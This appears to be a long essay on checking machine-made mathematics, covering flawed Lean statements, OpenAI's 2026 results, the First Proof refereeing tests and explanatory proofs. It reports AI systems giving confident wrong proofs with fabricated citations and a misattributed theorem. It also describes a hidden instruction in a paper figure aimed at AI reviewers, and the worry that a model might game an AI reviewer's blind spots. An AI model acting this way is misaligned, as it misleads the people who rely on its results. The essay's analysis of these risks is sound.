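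In the formal version, every solution had a lifetime T, declared as a real number. A solution could stay smooth forever only if T equaled infinity. No real number is infinite, so Mirek Olšák was able to prove in a few lines that no solution stays smooth forever.

Tomas Skrivan, who had spotted this flaw, had already pointed out another. The file gave the region of space only as a default value. Its author apparently thought this fixed the region, but anyone writing a proof can choose a different one. Skrivan suggested the empty set. An empty region has no points, so the equations of motion hold at all of them automatically, and any solution can be extended by one unit of time. Olšák used this to prove that no flow ever breaks down. Lean had now accepted proofs that every flow breaks down and that none does, and both proofs were correct but contained no fluid mechanics.

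Skrivan, who described the collection as mostly AI-generated, worried that an AI system might find such a trick and hide it in pages of respectable-looking mathematics. Jason Rute thought the community would quickly expose this in a claimed solution to a Millennium problem, and was more concerned about little theorems that nobody will scrutinize. His worry seems better founded than Skrivan's, because forum members found these errors within hours, but only once they had a reason to look, and people rarely have a reason to look closely at a minor theorem.

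*Formal Conjectures* (2025), a collection of open problems stated in Lean without proofs and hosted by Google DeepMind, warns users about this risk. Such statements are especially prone to error because nobody has yet worked through an argument that would expose a missing condition. The contributors rely on human review and plan to look for mistakes with AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. If a prover settles a famous open problem at once, the statement is probably wrong. The contributors also encourage test statements, which are short facts that a new definition should satisfy. For a new definition of "even", one could try to prove in Lean that 4 is even and 3 is not, and the version with fractions would fail at 3.

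A formal statement can express a question correctly and still allow a worthless answer. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. *Formal Conjectures* leaves a blank for the number. A program could fill the blank with "the least number of colors that works" and prove the result in one step. The collection's documentation says that filling the blank doesn't by itself solve the problem, and that people have to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

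The overall error rate for translations is hard to estimate. The *Formal Conjectures* documentation gives no count of errors. Jiang and colleagues treat autoformalization as a specification problem, because a translation may change a statement's meaning even when Lean accepts the result and it has been proved. They don't put the available measurements on one scale because the studies use different tasks and judges. Some studies measure how often Lean accepts a translation, which is weak evidence of how often the translation is right. Kevin Buzzard counted mismatches in about 13% of the results with code in OpenAI's October release, but that isn't an error rate for translation either, because OpenAI had not claimed that those files matched the papers.

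### Ten manuscripts and ten certificates

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems. According to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, and people then worked with the model to prepare manuscripts. The model then formalized each argument in what OpenAI calls a Lean certificate. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and credits the mathematical arguments to its system.

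A reader therefore has to decide whether the theorem in prose and the theorem in code are the same. For the Riemann hypothesis, a widely used Mathlib statement settled this question, but no such statement is available here. In the forum discussion on standards, Timothy Chow called this case considerably harder than that of a well-known conjecture. He wrote that even with a cooperative author, the average referee would struggle to make sure that a Lean theorem is the one in the preprint. Checking is harder still when the same model writes both versions, because a misunderstanding in the manuscript could carry over into the code, and the two would then agree.

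Some of the ten results have statements that take much more work to check than others. One result is a lower bound for multicolor Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before every coloring of its links with k colors contains a triangle of a single color. A reader needs to check the definitions of a network, a coloring and a triangle. Another result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras. A specialist would have to read layers of definitions to check that statement.

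One word in a formal definition can change what a proof establishes, as the result on sofic groups illustrates. Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can match any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. OpenAI's theorem is that some groups are not sofic, which had been a central open question. If the Lean definition required an exact match instead of a close one, fewer groups would qualify and it would be easier to find one that didn't. Group theorists have for decades known of groups that fail the exact version, so the certificate would only prove a known result.

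The order of words matters too. Another of the ten results is that any arithmetic formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, must have size at least on the order of n⁴/log n. This means that there is one positive constant c such that, for all large n, every formula has size at least c · n⁴/log n. If a translator reverses the order and writes "for every n there is a constant c", each n can have its own tiny constant and the claim becomes trivial.

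None of this suggests that OpenAI's certificates contain such mistakes. But a reader has to rule them out before vouching that a certificate supports its manuscript, and compiling the code doesn't help with that.

### The force in the Navier–Stokes theorem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives the size of the release as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute spoke of a problem that had "apparently been settled". What had been settled depends on one letter in the equation:

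∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

Here u is the velocity of the fluid, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. A second equation is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no smooth solution for all time. C and D are not the negations of A and B, because flows without a force could always stay smooth while some smooth force makes others break down.

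OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. According to its main theorem, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time t = 1 while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

The theorem is hard because the force f must be smooth. OpenAI notes that one can take any incompressible flow, work out the left-hand side of the equation and call the result f. For a flow that blows up, this force would normally become infinite too, and the theorem would show only that an infinite force produces infinite speed. The construction has to make the infinite parts of the left-hand side cancel so that f stays smooth through t = 1. A reader of the formal statement should therefore check the times at which it requires f to be smooth. If it required smoothness only before t = 1, the theorem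 would be nearly worthless. In the manuscript, f is smooth for all positive times.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean library for the result, describes its theorem for infinite space more briefly than the manuscript does. It states that there exist smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time, which is Fefferman's statement C. The description doesn't mention that the fluid starts from rest or that its speed becomes unbounded. To judge whether Lean has checked C, a reader can compare the description with the official wording, and the library includes challenge files for comparator. Anyone citing the flow that starts from rest has to find that claim in the code or rely on the manuscript.

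The effect of a condition also depends on whether it applies to the force or to the solution. A stricter condition on the force, such as smoothness, makes the theorem stronger because the force is harder to find. The theorem becomes weaker if the condition, for example bounded energy, is placed on the solution that is supposed not to exist, because fewer solutions are then ruled out. Statement C contains both kinds of condition, and a translator who applied one to the wrong object would change the difficulty of the problem.

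The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the force the central issue, and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rates the result against the prize's criteria. Statement C explicitly allows a force, so the force is a poor reason to doubt that the theorem fits the official wording. But it does limit what the theorem means, because OpenAI has not shown that a fluid can blow up without an external force. Deleting f from the theorem would not prove this, since the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest with no force on it.

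OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), opens with the claim that the equations can develop a singularity and mentions the force only further down. Reporters had trouble keeping track of the force. The Next Web says that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had solved the unforced version of a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says that its own agents solved the unforced version and that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the forced one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes result that Understanding AI calls stronger than OpenAI's. A reader again needs the exact statement to know how it is stronger.

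### Could machines take over the comparison?

AI systems already translate mathematics into Lean, so they might also check the translations. A model could put a formal statement back into prose, or look for junk values and contradictory hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues describe FormalAlign, which scores how well a formal statement matches its source. People tire and skip definitions, so a model that reads every definition may well catch slips that a hurried referee would miss. But Jiang and colleagues say that a good FormalAlign score can reduce the work of reviewing without establishing that the two statements mean the same thing. The kernel can't confirm the score either, for the same reason that it couldn't check the translation.

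Redundancy looks more promising because the kernel can do some of the checking. Several teams could formalize the same problem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If Mathlib's statement with zeta and Gomes and Kontorovich's statement with eta are equivalent, a mistake in one must have a counterpart in the other, which is unlikely given how much their definitions differ. Such a comparison would have immediately exposed the error in the Navier–Stokes statement of January 2026, since no correct version could be equivalent to it.

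Still, equivalent versions could all be wrong. If a textbook leaves out the condition "greater than 2", ten careful teams working from it will write ten equivalent statements of a false conjecture. Models trained on much the same text may also share a misreading. Equivalence proofs show that the versions are either all correct or all wrong, so someone still has to recognize at least one of them as the intended claim.

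Park holds that this recognition takes human judgment, which no certificate can contain. He is right about the certificate, but it doesn't follow that only a human could ever judge well. A model whose readings had matched those of experts over many years would deserve some trust, as a reliable colleague does. People would then be trusting its readings without checking them, and they would need experts who had read enough statements themselves to judge its record. Proofs that formal statements are equivalent make the work easier for these experts, who can then read the plainest version. For the Riemann hypothesis that might be Lagarias's inequality, which a student can test at n = 6 with a pocket calculator.

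## How well can people check a machine-written proof by reading it?

Many machine-made results come as prose with no Lean code, and the only check is a person who reads them. Mathematicians have always checked each other's work this way, so there is evidence from before AI about how many errors a careful reader catches.

### Proofs written by people

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who ran a seminar on it and worked for about four years. They checked many individual claims, some of which took weeks, and found each one correct. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported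 that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The editor told Hales that the referees were too exhausted to continue, and the journal published the paper in 2005.

The 99% figure was a judgment based on samples. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the referees check 100 steps chosen at random. They will miss the error nine times out of ten. Real referees do better because they focus on steps that look doubtful, but this helps little when the error is in a step that looks routine. Hales and his collaborators finished their formal proof in August 2014, and it confirmed that the referees had been right about the theorem. Along the way, the team published a list of errors in the text the referees had read, and was able to repair them.

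Readers also disagree about proofs short enough to check completely. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates who were judging short purported proofs, and reported in 2012 that even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about which were valid. The following year the two of them, with Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber, published a study in which 109 research mathematicians judged a single argument from undergraduate calculus. In essence, it started from the formula

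∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1),

which holds for every k except −1. As k approaches −1, the right-hand side approaches log x, and so, the argument ran, the integral of 1/t is log x.

The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. This can fail for a function that equals n between 0 and 1/n and 0 everywhere else. Its integral is 1 for every n, yet its value at any given point is 0 once n is large enough. The step is valid for powers of t, but justifying it takes another line. Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians called the argument valid and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more inclined than pure ones to accept it. When the researchers showed the objection to those who had accepted the argument, most of them kept their verdict. This was probably due more to a different view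 of which gaps a proof may contain than to an oversight. Two referees who disagree about a machine's proof may likewise have seen the same flaw and judged it differently.

### First Proof's first batch

At the start of 2026, most tests of AI systems in mathematics still used contest questions. In February, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (2026), a test closer to research, with ten questions from their own work whose answers they had never made public. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and gave anyone a week to try the questions. They didn't grade the attempts, and their paper left open how to grade them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that public models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems. Experts who read the proofs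 found two of the ten correct.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and shared its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six of them (for problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only the other five, because the company had concluded from the organizers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

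Before releasing the proofs, OpenAI staff had suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand steps that experts found hard to follow, had it go back and forth with ChatGPT to verify the arguments, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. The faulty proof still received a favorable verdict after all of this. OpenAI claimed only that the remaining five had a high chance of being correct, and nobody had formally refereed them.

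### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The second batch was a proper test with formal grading, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages that another expert had refereed. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, software that calls a public model many times and combines its output. They were ProofCouncil (from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton).

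This produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each, one fewer than planned because a technical fault left ProofCouncil without a solution to one problem. The organizers labeled the solutions with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written each one. Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June, and two or three of them read each solution. They graded it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection, and the editors combined their reports into one verdict.

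The important boundary is between minor and major revisions. When a solution contained a real error, the organizers told referees to ask whether they would trust any competent specialist to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the revisions were minor. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be graded as needing minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

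| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If the top two grades count as a pass, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The editors rated a solution flawless for only three problems. Timeouts corrupted part of Momus's run, which may partly explain its poor results.

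The referees did not always agree. On ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, one wanted minor revisions for unclear wording while the other thought the proof essentially flawless. They argued longer over its answer to problem 8. The proof cited two sources for a fact it relied on, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to call for major revisions or reject the solution, and the editors rejected it.

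*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a rough measure of how common such splits were. To build a test for AI graders, it discards one system's solutions and, of the about 30 that remain, keeps only the 16 on which the referees agreed. The referees had therefore differed over nearly half. Some of these differences may have been as slight as the one over problem 1, and referees who disagree about wording can still agree that a theorem is proved.

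### What the wrong proofs looked like

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the systems tended to work through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step. A solution might justify that step by appeal to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that doesn't contain the result.

Problem 3 shows how convincing this can be. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin independently lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. With two coins of weight 1/2 and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if both land heads. That has probability 0.36, which is less than 0.6, so the condition fails. One might suspect that it holds for every p up to 1/3, but the contributors could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

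ChatGPT's solution covered the whole range up to 1/3. It reduced the problem to two lemmas, and the referees thought this reduction was correct. ChatGPT cited sources for both lemmas, but neither lemma appears in them, and one would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. A referee who trusted the citations would have accepted a proof of far more than the contributors knew how to prove. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem itself and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

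A small change to a real theorem is harder to catch. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution, one that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT's proof used a published result that holds at almost every point as if it held at every point, and that difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. The referees said a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

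Several other failures did much less harm because the systems reported them. ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved the main result of problem 4, and the Moonshot Harness reported the gap in its answer to problem 5. A reader can put such a paper aside quickly, but an expert may spend days on a false claim of a complete proof.

Part of the difficulty is that readers cannot judge a machine-written proof by its style, as Terence Tao, one of the principal investigators behind the Moonshot Harness, has pointed out. People find it hard to write a clear, well-organized account of an argument they have not understood, so the quality of their writing is some evidence of the quality of their thought. Referees have long relied on this, if only to decide where to look first. A language model, however, can produce polished prose whether or not the argument works.

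The referees' reports support his view. The referees found ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 generally lucid and readable, but the crucial step was missing. Its answer to problem 6 was essentially flawless mathematically, though one referee called it "not well written".

By the third batch, in October 2026, the systems made fewer mistakes. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its own, solved seven. The rules had also changed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.5 counts as a pass and a wrong proof scores worse than no proof. Jiang and colleagues note that this scale counts the burden of reading a wrong proof as part of the result. They also warn against pooling the two batches into one success rate, since the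 problems and the scoring differ.

Correct proofs were still hard to read. Even ProofCouncil received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its answers, and referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Wrong proofs may also become harder to spot as they become rarer, because a referee who has just read nine correct arguments has less reason to suspect the tenth.

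### The 722 manuscripts

At least two experts read every solution in First Proof. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which had no such arrangement, consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unverified ones might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs and that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. A company representative said about half of the work was released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

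OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The difference matters for judging how well the company checks its own output, but either way the error was found only after publication.

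The three withdrawn manuscripts are about 0.4% of the 722, and the 17 withdrawn or revised are 2.4%. These figures reflect only what people noticed within a day, when almost nobody had read most of the manuscripts, so they are not error rates. Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the half or more that have no Lean proof.

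Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Outsiders can't estimate how many of the released results are false without knowing what the model did when it failed. The model worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so roughly 3,600 didn't lead to a published result. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly reports success in 1% of its failures. That would put about 36 false results into the release, nearly a tenth of the 372 groups.

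The manuscripts vary greatly in readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In an article summarized by 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He couldn't follow it and said that as a referee he would have rejected it at once, though this doesn't show whether the proof is correct. A journal can ask an author to rewrite such a paper, but this one was written by a model that the public cannot use.

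### How long would it take to read them?

The second batch of First Proof allows a rough estimate of how long referees spent reading each solution. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days have 480 hours in total. They read 39 solutions two or three times each, or about 98 readings, so each reading took just under five hours. That is about 25 minutes a page if every solution filled the 12 pages allowed. Many were probably shorter, so the referees probably spent more time on each page.

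The time needed to read a set of papers is the number of papers multiplied by the pages per paper, the hours per page, and the readers per paper. If 58% of the 722 manuscripts lack a Lean proof, that leaves about 420 to read. This estimate assumes an average of 30 pages, two readers per paper, and a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Pace per page | One reader, one manuscript | Two readers, all 420 | Working years |
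|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 12.5 hours | 10,500 hours | 6 |
| 1 hour | 30 hours | 25,200 hours | 14 |
| 2 hours | 60 hours | 50,400 hours | 28 |

The average length is a guess, and doubling it doubles every figure. The top row is almost certainly too optimistic, because the First Proof referees were experts on the exact problem they were checking, and reading several answers to the same problem takes less effort per answer.

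The main constraint is how few people are qualified to read any given paper, since even 28 years of work, shared among several hundred mathematicians, would come to a few weeks each. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. At 25 minutes a page, reading thirty such manuscripts properly would take him more than nine 40-hour weeks. OpenAI puts the average computation behind a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, less than a quarter of the time one reader would need in the top row.

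A single long proof raises the same problem. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. At 25 minutes a page, one careful reading would take about 12 weeks of full-time work.

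Reading could go faster if people started in the right place. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Because some manuscripts depend on others, the sign error invalidated three at once. A referee who starts with results that many others rely on will therefore learn more per hour than one who takes them in order.

### Can AI reviewers sort them first?

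If a model can write hundreds of papers, other models can read them without getting tired. If these reviewers could sort the papers well enough for people to spend their time on the doubtful ones, they wouldn't have to certify any.

First Proof's third batch gives some indirect evidence that this can work. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra among other models, got two more problems right than Astra alone, at a cost of $1,888 against $36. The gain may come partly from checking and partly from making more attempts, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems, which saved the referees from reading up to five bad proofs, but two of the five answers it did submit still failed.

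*Pseudo-Formalization* tests AI graders against the errors that referees found in the second batch. The graders had no access to GitHub or the First Proof website, to keep them from looking up the referees' reports. Of the 16 proofs in the test, 13 are flawed and three are correct. A program that called every proof flawed would be right 81% of the time, so accuracy on this set means little without a separate count of the correct proofs wrongly rejected. With only three correct proofs, each wrong rejection raises the false-rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

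People who use AI graders often qualify the graders' verdicts. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) instructs a model to grade a submission's prose and code separately, and when it supplies earlier AI reviews, it warns that they may be wrong. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That may be good advice, but experts would still have to check the result.

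An AI reviewer can also fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a person. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a retracted biomechanics paper in which someone had hidden an instruction to AI reviewers inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the color of the graph. A proof-writing model trained to satisfy an AI reviewer could cause similar trouble without a hidden message, because it may learn which kinds of gap the reviewer tends to miss.

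Even a good AI reviewer would miss some wrong manuscripts. Suppose that 42 of the 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs are wrong, and that the reviewer flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about 38 of each, so people would have 76 manuscripts to read instead of 420. That would cut the 28 working years in the bottom row to about five. But around four wrong manuscripts would remain among the 344 the reviewer passed, and people would have no particular reason to read those four.

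## What does an explanatory proof give that a correct proof may lack?

Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why its theorem holds, which a correct proof may fail to do. They disagree about what makes a proof explanatory, and some doubt that any proof is. A simple arithmetic example illustrates the disagreement.

### Sixteen numbers and 37

Take the keys 1 to 9 of a calculator:

```
7 8 9
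4 5 6
1 2 3
```

If you type the three digits in a row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad, then the same digits backwards, the resulting number is divisible by 37. The bottom row gives 123321, or 321123 if you start from the right. There are sixteen such numbers, two for each of the eight lines. The puzzle appeared in *The Mathematical Gazette* in 1986, and the philosopher Marc Lange compares two proofs of the result in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (2016).

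One way to prove this is to divide each of the sixteen numbers by 37: 123321 = 37 × 3333, 741147 = 37 × 20031, and so on. This proof is complete and correct, but anyone who works through it will probably end up more puzzled than before.

The algebraic proof uses something the lines have in common. Along any line of the keypad, the digits change by equal steps (1 in a row, 3 in a column, 4 or 2 on a diagonal). So the digits are a, a + d and a + 2d, where d is negative if they go down. The six-digit number is then

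100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a
= 111111a + 12210d
= 1221(91a + 10d).

Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, every calculator number is divisible by 37. For 123321, a and d are both 1, and 1221 × 101 = 123321.

The algebra also shows what happens with digits that don't lie on a line of the keypad, which the sixteen divisions don't cover. The digits 1, 3 and 5 are not on a line, but they go up by equal steps, so 37 must divide 135531 as well. For unequal steps, suppose the digits are a, a + d and a + 2d + e, where e is the difference between the third digit and the value that equal steps would give it. This adds 1100e to a multiple of 37. Because 37 is prime and doesn't divide 1100, and e is always between −18 and 18, 37 divides the new number if and only if e is 0, which means the steps are equal. For example, 37 doesn't divide 124421, where e is 1.

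Someone might still ask why 1221 divides both 111111 and 12210, which looks like a coincidence. A proof by addition explains the divisibility by 37 without this apparent coincidence. The number 123321 equals 999 × 123 plus the sum 123 + 321, and 999 is 27 × 37, so 37 divides 123321 if it divides the sum. If you write 321 under 123, every column adds up to twice the middle digit because the digits are equally spaced. The sum is therefore 222 times the middle digit, and 222 is 6 × 37. Likewise, 951 + 159 = 1110, which is 222 × 5. So 37 divides these numbers because it divides 111, and both 999 and 222 are multiples of 111.

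The addition seems to explain more than the algebra, and the algebra more than the checking. In *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, Wilhelm argues that philosophers should start from such comparisons instead of sorting proofs into those that explain and those that don't. On his account, whether one proof explains more than another depends on how simple the proofs are and how deep a structure they use.

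### What makes a proof explain?

Mark Steiner began the modern debate in 1978 by proposing that an explanatory proof makes it evident that the theorem depends on a "characterizing property", one that distinguishes an object from others in the same family. If you substitute a different member of the family in the proof, the theorem should no longer follow, and you should be able to see what replaces it. One of his examples is the proof that no fraction a/b has the square 2. If one did, a² would equal 2b². But the prime factorization of a square contains an even number of 2s, so a² has an even number of them and 2b² an odd number. The argument fails for 4, as it should, because 4 has a whole-number square root.

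The algebraic proof does very well on Steiner's test. Take the family to be all sets of three digits typed forwards and then backwards, and let equal steps be the characterizing property. If the third digit is 1 too high, the proof yields a new theorem that every such number leaves remainder 27 when divided by 37. The checking proof has nothing to vary, since a new set of digits just means another division. However, the test gives this result only because the chosen family excludes I-shaped or L-shaped patterns, other keypads and other number bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) notes that Steiner left "family" undefined. Lange adds that some good explanations don't survive variation. For example, a proof that uses the symmetry of an isosceles trapezoid can't be adapted to a lopsided one, which lacks that symmetry.

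Philip Kitcher held that an argument explains if it belongs to the collection that derives the most results from the fewest patterns of argument, with strict limits on what counts as an instance of a pattern. Writing a number in terms of its digits and taking out a common factor is a good candidate, because the same pattern yields the school rules for divisibility by 3, 9 and 11. But "divide and see" is also a single pattern, and it settles every question of this kind about a finite list of numbers. Lange makes this objection to Kitcher about brute-force methods in general. Kitcher could answer that "divide and see" is too loose to count as one pattern, but then the verdict depends on how one counts patterns, and most people can see without counting that the algebra explains more. However, Kitcher meant his account for whole bodies of knowledge, so a single puzzle is not its best test.

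Lange's own account starts from whatever strikes people about the theorem, which here is that one number divides all sixteen calculator numbers. Asking why means asking what else the sixteen share because they are calculator numbers, and the equal steps in their digits are such a property. The proof that checks each number separately doesn't identify a shared property, so it makes the result look like a coincidence.

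Another theorem is striking because all its outcomes are equally likely. A coin lands heads with probability p, where p is a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. If the coin is tossed 2,000 times, every total from 0 to 2,000 heads has the same probability, 1/2001. A page of integration proves this, with everything canceling at the end. The mathematician Paul Zeitz prefers to replace the tosses with 2,000 more random numbers, counting each one below p as heads. The number of heads then depends only on where p falls when all 2,001 numbers are put in order, and p is equally likely to fall in any position. This proof shows that the totals are equally likely because all 2,001 numbers are chosen in the same way.

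*Explanation* (2023) defines an explanation more formally, as a uniform proof of a general statement that is then applied to the case at hand. You can confirm by multiplying that 12345679 × 36 is a row of nine 4s, but it is more helpful to know that 12345679 × 9 is a row of nine 1s, so that multiplying by 9k gives k times that row. The algebraic proof also fits this definition, since it covers every a and d and is then applied to the keypad. But the definition doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the general proof. A proof that established the Riemann hypothesis for every Dirichlet L-function at once and then took the zeta function as a special case would count as an explanation even if nobody learned anything from it.

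Michael Resnik and David Kushner, the best-known sceptics, doubted in 1987 that any proof is explanatory in itself. They held that a proof is explanatory for an audience if it is the kind of proof the audience wants. On this view, the checking proof is explanatory for a teacher who wants her class to practise long division. Lange replies that the class will still wonder why the division by 37 keeps working. The sceptics are probably right that people use "explains" for several things they like in a proof. But arithmetic determines whether divisibility by 37 depends on the equal steps, regardless of what the audience wants.

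### Methods and understanding

People get more from a proof than its conclusion and an explanation. In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) describes his conclusion that such an oracle would end mathematics. Rav thought the essence of mathematics was inventing methods, tools and concepts, which people do while looking for proofs. If asked about the calculator numbers, the oracle would say yes sixteen times, and nobody would think of writing the digits as a, a + d and a + 2d.

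Good explanations and useful methods don't always occur in the same proof. Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, refers to her earlier argument that explanatory proofs don't generally help mathematicians to reuse what they have. The calculator proofs give this some support. The addition explains more than the algebra but is useful for fewer problems, because it relies on 37 dividing 999. A proof can also supply methods without being correct. Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper *Analysis Situs* founded algebraic topology but was full of errors. Weatherall and Wolfson trace the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century, to one of his false claims.

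The Fields medalist William Thurston thought that the aim of mathematics was human understanding. His 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* discusses the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought this was because the calculation hadn't helped them understand the result, not because they doubted it. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want a list.

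Thurston's claim is too strong if it means nothing else matters. An engineer who needs a bound on the error in a calculation may be content to know that the bound is true. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes Thurston with approval but lists several goals, including solving problems and training the next generation. He says that progress on one used to bring progress on the others. A person who solved a hard problem nearly always understood something new, so mathematicians could take solved problems as a sign of growing understanding, which they can't do when a machine solves the problem.

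### Understanding as something a person can do

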